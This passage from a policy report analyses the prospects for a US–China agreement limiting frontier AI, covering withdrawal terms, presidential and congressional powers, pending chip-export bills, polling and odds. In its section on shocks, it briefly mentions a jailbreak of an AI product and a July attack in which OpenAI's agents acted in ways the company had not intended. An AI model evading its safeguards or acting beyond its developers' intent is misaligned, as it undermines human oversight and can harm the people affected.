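Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months. A country outside the agreement that obtained enough chips to catch up might build a data centre for them as quickly, and members would want to be free to respond by then. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier survey.

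If a deal transferred technology, a member could also collect what it wanted and then leave, a danger O'Keefe saw in his own plan. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has the weapons. To guard against this, Washington would want a longer notice period, with inspectors and cameras staying until it ended. It would also want the right to stop hosted access and new chip sales the day a member gave notice. China would ask for the same inspections in American data centres, and for some assurance that Washington could not invent an extraordinary event to cut it off.

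## Who in Washington would have to agree, and what could move them?

A president acting almost alone could begin sharing frontier AI with a foreign government. Most of Plan A would also need Congress and the companies to cooperate, and the courts might block part of it. In early December 2026, Congress was close to limiting the president's freedom to allow chip sales to China.

### What a president can do alone

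Export licences are the president's most flexible tool. Officials can change their terms without a vote in Congress, as they did with the H20 and H200 chips. In 2018 the first Trump administration banned American firms from selling parts to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for seven years, which threatened to cripple it. Just Security's *Trump’s Balancing Act with China on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that Trump then reversed the ban in return for concessions that included a $1.4 billion fine. So he has traded away a security control before, against the wishes of politicians who want a hard line on Beijing. An AI deal would be different because the Chinese government, rather than one company, would have to promise restraint.

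A president can also sign an executive agreement without the Senate's consent. Such an agreement could cover an exchange of testing methods or a channel for reporting incidents, but the next president could end it just as easily. Chinese negotiators will remember that Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which President Obama had never submitted to the Senate as a treaty.

It is unclear whether the president could agree to a ceiling on AI training without a treaty or new legislation. American arms control law requires one or the other before the president can commit the country to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner." A ceiling on training would matter to the armed forces, but a frontier model is also a commercial product, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it is an armament.

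The president can ask companies to act voluntarily. The unpublished framework for new models suggests that companies usually comply when they fear something worse. A company might well give an allied government hosted access, which brings in revenue, but it would have much more reason to refuse to publish its training methods.

### What needs Congress or could end up in court

In Plan A's scenario, an alarmed president quickly takes charge of the laboratories, reorganises the country's data centres and accepts foreign inspectors. Friedman objects that the American government does not work like this, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, several agencies have overlapping authority, and the states influence energy and construction. Friedman thinks the plan assumes that the United States can direct industry as China does, and that China's institutions are as open as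 American ones.

Money is probably the smallest problem. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The largest AI companies already spend far more than this every year, so the industry could afford it.

Forcing companies to publish their methods would be much harder. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so a government that discloses them may owe compensation, which could be very large for frontier AI methods. A president who acted without Congress would be in an even weaker position. In 1952 the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it.

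The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, might cover some emergency orders. Congress extended it in December 2025, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025). But it would be strange to give American companies' secrets to China under a law meant to strengthen American defence.

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. A president can instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by ordinary law, as Nixon did in 1972 with a temporary limit on nuclear missiles. This is easier, but it still requires support from both parties because it usually takes 60 votes in the Senate.

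| Step | Who has to agree | Who could stop or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| License chips or allow hosted access | The president and the seller | Congress, by law; the next president |
| Exchange safety methods, set up an incident channel | The president | The next president |
| Pay for inspectors and monitoring equipment | Congress | Congress, each year |
| Make companies publish their methods or stop training | Congress, in practice | Courts, on property or free-speech grounds |
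| Bind the country by treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | 34 senators; a later president who withdraws |

The steps in the upper rows are easy to take and to reverse. The firmest promise to China is in the last row, but it is also the one Washington is least likely to deliver.

### The chip bills of December 2026

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and members attach other measures to it because presidents rarely veto it. The act signed in December 2025 included the FIGHT China Act, on American investment in China, but not the Gain AI Act, a chip measure that Nvidia had lobbied against with White House backing. In 2018 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban on ZTE, but negotiators removed the provision.

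Three chip measures were pending in the next defence bill on 5 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely.
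- Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to make sure that someone keeps track of advanced AI chips after they leave the country, either by locating them or by checking inventories.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own rules.

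The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with bipartisan support. In July they became part of a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, and the ban on the best chips shrank from two years to 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a reposted news item. The title page of *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by October the full House had passed its defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one.

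A scandal then helped the bills advance. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the smuggling reports. Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump vouched for him.

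On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that his approval was the last the leaders needed to include them in the final package. Neither house had yet voted on it.

The bills have a better chance than their predecessors. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that Trump wants the defence money, so he will have to sign almost anything in the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

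If the ban becomes law this winter, Washington could not offer China its best chips until about the middle of 2028, unless the final text allows exceptions. Mallaby's exchange of chips for restraint would then need an act of Congress. The 30-day window may matter less, because if it works like the one for arms sales, Congress could block a sale only by passing a resolution that the president could veto. As these accounts describe them, the bills cover chips and chipmaking machines, so they would leave decisions about model weights and training methods to the executive branch.

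Other bills were further from passing. In August Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced four bills on export controls and Chinese espionage. One would require an annual report comparing China's chips, data centres and models with those of the United States and its partners, according to *US senators target China tech loopholes* (IANS, 2026). Such reports could help negotiators agree on how far apart the two countries are. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. That power would make it easier for a president to apply an agreed ceiling at home.

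### Who wants what

The officials who want American AI to be Helberg's "global default" would willingly share it with paying customers. A ceiling on American models would work against their aim, since a better product wins more of the market. Their allies outside government include a former Republican congressman, whose *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues that the defence bill should leave the chip industry alone, and a trade group that includes Nvidia, which says the restrictions could weaken American competitiveness.

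China hawks in both parties hold the opposite view of chips. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, summed up the three bills as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips". Husted says China's strategy "has never been to compete, but to steal and exploit". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

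Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which will not make it easier to sell chips to Beijing. On the eve of Xi's September visit, Warren and the Senate's Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, held a news conference to pressure Trump over his dealings with Xi, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, and would normally become its chair.

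Trump has seemed more willing to sell chips than to accept limits on AI. If the new majority prefers limits to sales, it and Trump would each support a different part of the deal.

The case for Trump as a dealmaker predates the scandal. In December 2024 he suggested that the United States and China could "work together to solve all of the world's problems". Just Security compared him to Nixon, whose reputation as an anti-communist let him open relations with China in 1972, but considered an AI deal unlikely. Brundage and Werner (2025) were more hopeful in *America First Meets Safety First*, arguing that a president who cares more about interests than values has less to quarrel about with Beijing. They also took his remark about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control of it.

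One remark is weak evidence, and his record since then is mostly about trade. Also, Nixon could make concessions because the hawks trusted him on China. After Trump's intervention for Huang, many in Congress would see a concession on chips as a favour to Nvidia.

Nvidia has softened its position. Huang told senators on 3 December that computers containing its chips do get smuggled into China, which the company had denied until prosecutors brought charges in 2025. He also seemed to support the bill his company had fought, and Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it, "and now you're saying you're for it?" The company has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from weaker chips. It therefore has less to lose from a ban than it did a year ago.

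Chip controls help the American companies that build frontier models by holding back their Chinese competitors, and a deal like Plan A would make those companies give up their secrets. Some of their employees and executives support pacing AI development, but that doesn't mean they want to help competitors like Alibaba catch up.

AI safety campaigners disagree about chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that wants stronger AI safeguards, supports the three bills. In the long run, such laws could take away what a president might offer Beijing. Kokotajlo is more flexible, and his list of useful first steps includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and either enforcing export controls or repealing them. He also suggests that companies might have to reserve 80% of their compute for customers, leaving 20% for research.

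### What voters think

Americans are more cautious about AI than their government is. Asked to choose in a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). In an April 2026 survey, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead as a result (Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

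Support for federal oversight varies with the wording of the question. *The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, tested eight wordings in June 2026 and found between 59% and 78% in favour.

Voters can support slowing AI down without supporting sharing it. In a 2024 poll, 63% of voters thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to adversaries like China, and 14% disagreed, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. A majority in both parties favoured a ban, including 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats.

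Americans are less hostile to China than that result suggests. American Compass, which wants tighter chip controls, surveyed 1,000 people with YouGov in May 2026. They saw China as a rival or adversary, yet 59% thought opening trade with it had been mostly good for the United States, and among the youngest adults the share was 82%. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) reports another poll from that month, which found that Americans regard China as an economic rival seeking global dominance but want strong trade with it and lower tariffs.

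Most Americans support a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. The University of Maryland presented people with arguments for and against a ban, and 74% then wanted the United States to work for a treaty enforced by an international agency, down from 81% in 2024. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. This is an encouraging sign of public support for mutual limits with inspectors, but the question did not cover giving China anything.

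Voters also misjudge which country leads in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults in the last week of June, when American models were ahead. About three times as many named China as the more advanced country as named the United States, though many were unsure. A president could tell such voters that they would lose little by accepting parity, while an opponent could say that it would be madness to help a country that is already winning.

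### How far have shocks moved policy?

The incidents of 2026 quickly changed policy, but none led the government to offer a rival more technology, although supporters of a deal often expect a frightening incident to change minds in Washington.

The reported jailbreak in June alarmed officials about misuse, and they cut off foreign users within days. They restored access when Anthropic improved its safeguards.

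The attack on Hugging Face in July was closer to the accident that Plan A's supporters have in mind, because OpenAI's agents did something the company had not intended. It made the danger much easier to explain. By September, worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But the two governments had already agreed in May to talk about AI, so the attack at most made those talks more urgent. The published results of the talks contained no limit on either country's AI.

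The Nvidia scandal did more than either incident to change what Congress might pass, although it involved no AI malfunction. Lawmakers already had bills to restrict chips, and the scandal gave them a reason to act and made it politically damaging for the White House to defend Nvidia. According to Reuters, White House officials discussed whether Commerce Secretary Lutnick should leave his post. The scandal probably doesn't explain the November rule on remote access, which is too long for officials to have written in the few days after the news.

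A shock seems to mostly speed up whatever officials and lawmakers have already prepared. They had the export control power in June and the chip bills in November, but nobody in government had published a draft agreement with China that they could take up after the July attack. A worse accident might therefore lead to a deal if negotiators had already worked out the terms. Otherwise, it would more likely lead to tighter controls at home, especially if people blamed China.

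### A smaller lead, or inspections that work

A Chinese breakthrough would probably push Washington to compete harder at first. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American companies, and his administration later pursued an action plan to keep the lead. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 also made Washington more willing to share technology, but with Britain and other allies rather than rivals.

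The lead's steady narrowing during 2026 has had a similar effect so far. By November the gap between the best public models was about three months, and Congress was preparing to tighten the controls. Many lawmakers blame smuggling and weak enforcement for China's progress, so they see a smaller lead as a reason to enforce the rules better. They might change their minds if China caught up despite strict enforcement, because they could no longer hope to win by blocking chips. The 18-month ban would test this fairly well.

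Proof that inspections work has moved the Senate before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the Senate did not approve it for 16 years, largely because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site. The governments then agreed on better inspections, and the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 in 1990. Brundage and Werner recommend that joint experiment as a model for AI.

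The Cold War was also ending by 1990, so the measurements alone don't explain the outcome. The treaty also did not require the United States to give up a lead. Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal whether a country has broken a promise but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the deal as power shifts. Working inspections would address the fear that China would cheat, but they would not persuade a senator who objects to parity even if China keeps its word.

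China hawks may end up building some of the tools for verifying a deal. If the Chip Security Act passes, the government will learn where many exported chips are. Nvidia announced on 30 November that some of its foreign cloud customers must install software that can track its processors for government audits. Both measures are meant to catch smugglers, but a future negotiator could use the same records to check declarations under a deal.

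### The odds

The people who most want a deal think one is unlikely. In late July, the AI Futures Project estimated a 5–20% chance of Plan A or something like it. Friedman reports that the individual authors gave a lower range, 3–15%, for the plan itself. The ranges are compatible because the first covers more outcomes.

A signed deal might not last either. If the estimate of a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years is right, the chance of a deal that survives its first decade intact is only about half the chance of signing one, or 3% to 10% on the higher range and 2% to 8% on the lower. Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

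These judgements come from a small group with a strong interest in the subject, who may overrate a plan they spent months on or underrate Washington because they are so worried. The Atlantic Council gave no number in its headline, but advised readers not to count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI, and not to count them out either.

Timing makes agreement less likely. In the plan's scenario, a president decides in 2028 or 2029. The pending ban on chip sales would run until about the middle of 2028, and the next president takes office in January 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, even a president elected on a promise to slow down would take office just too late to prevent that automation.
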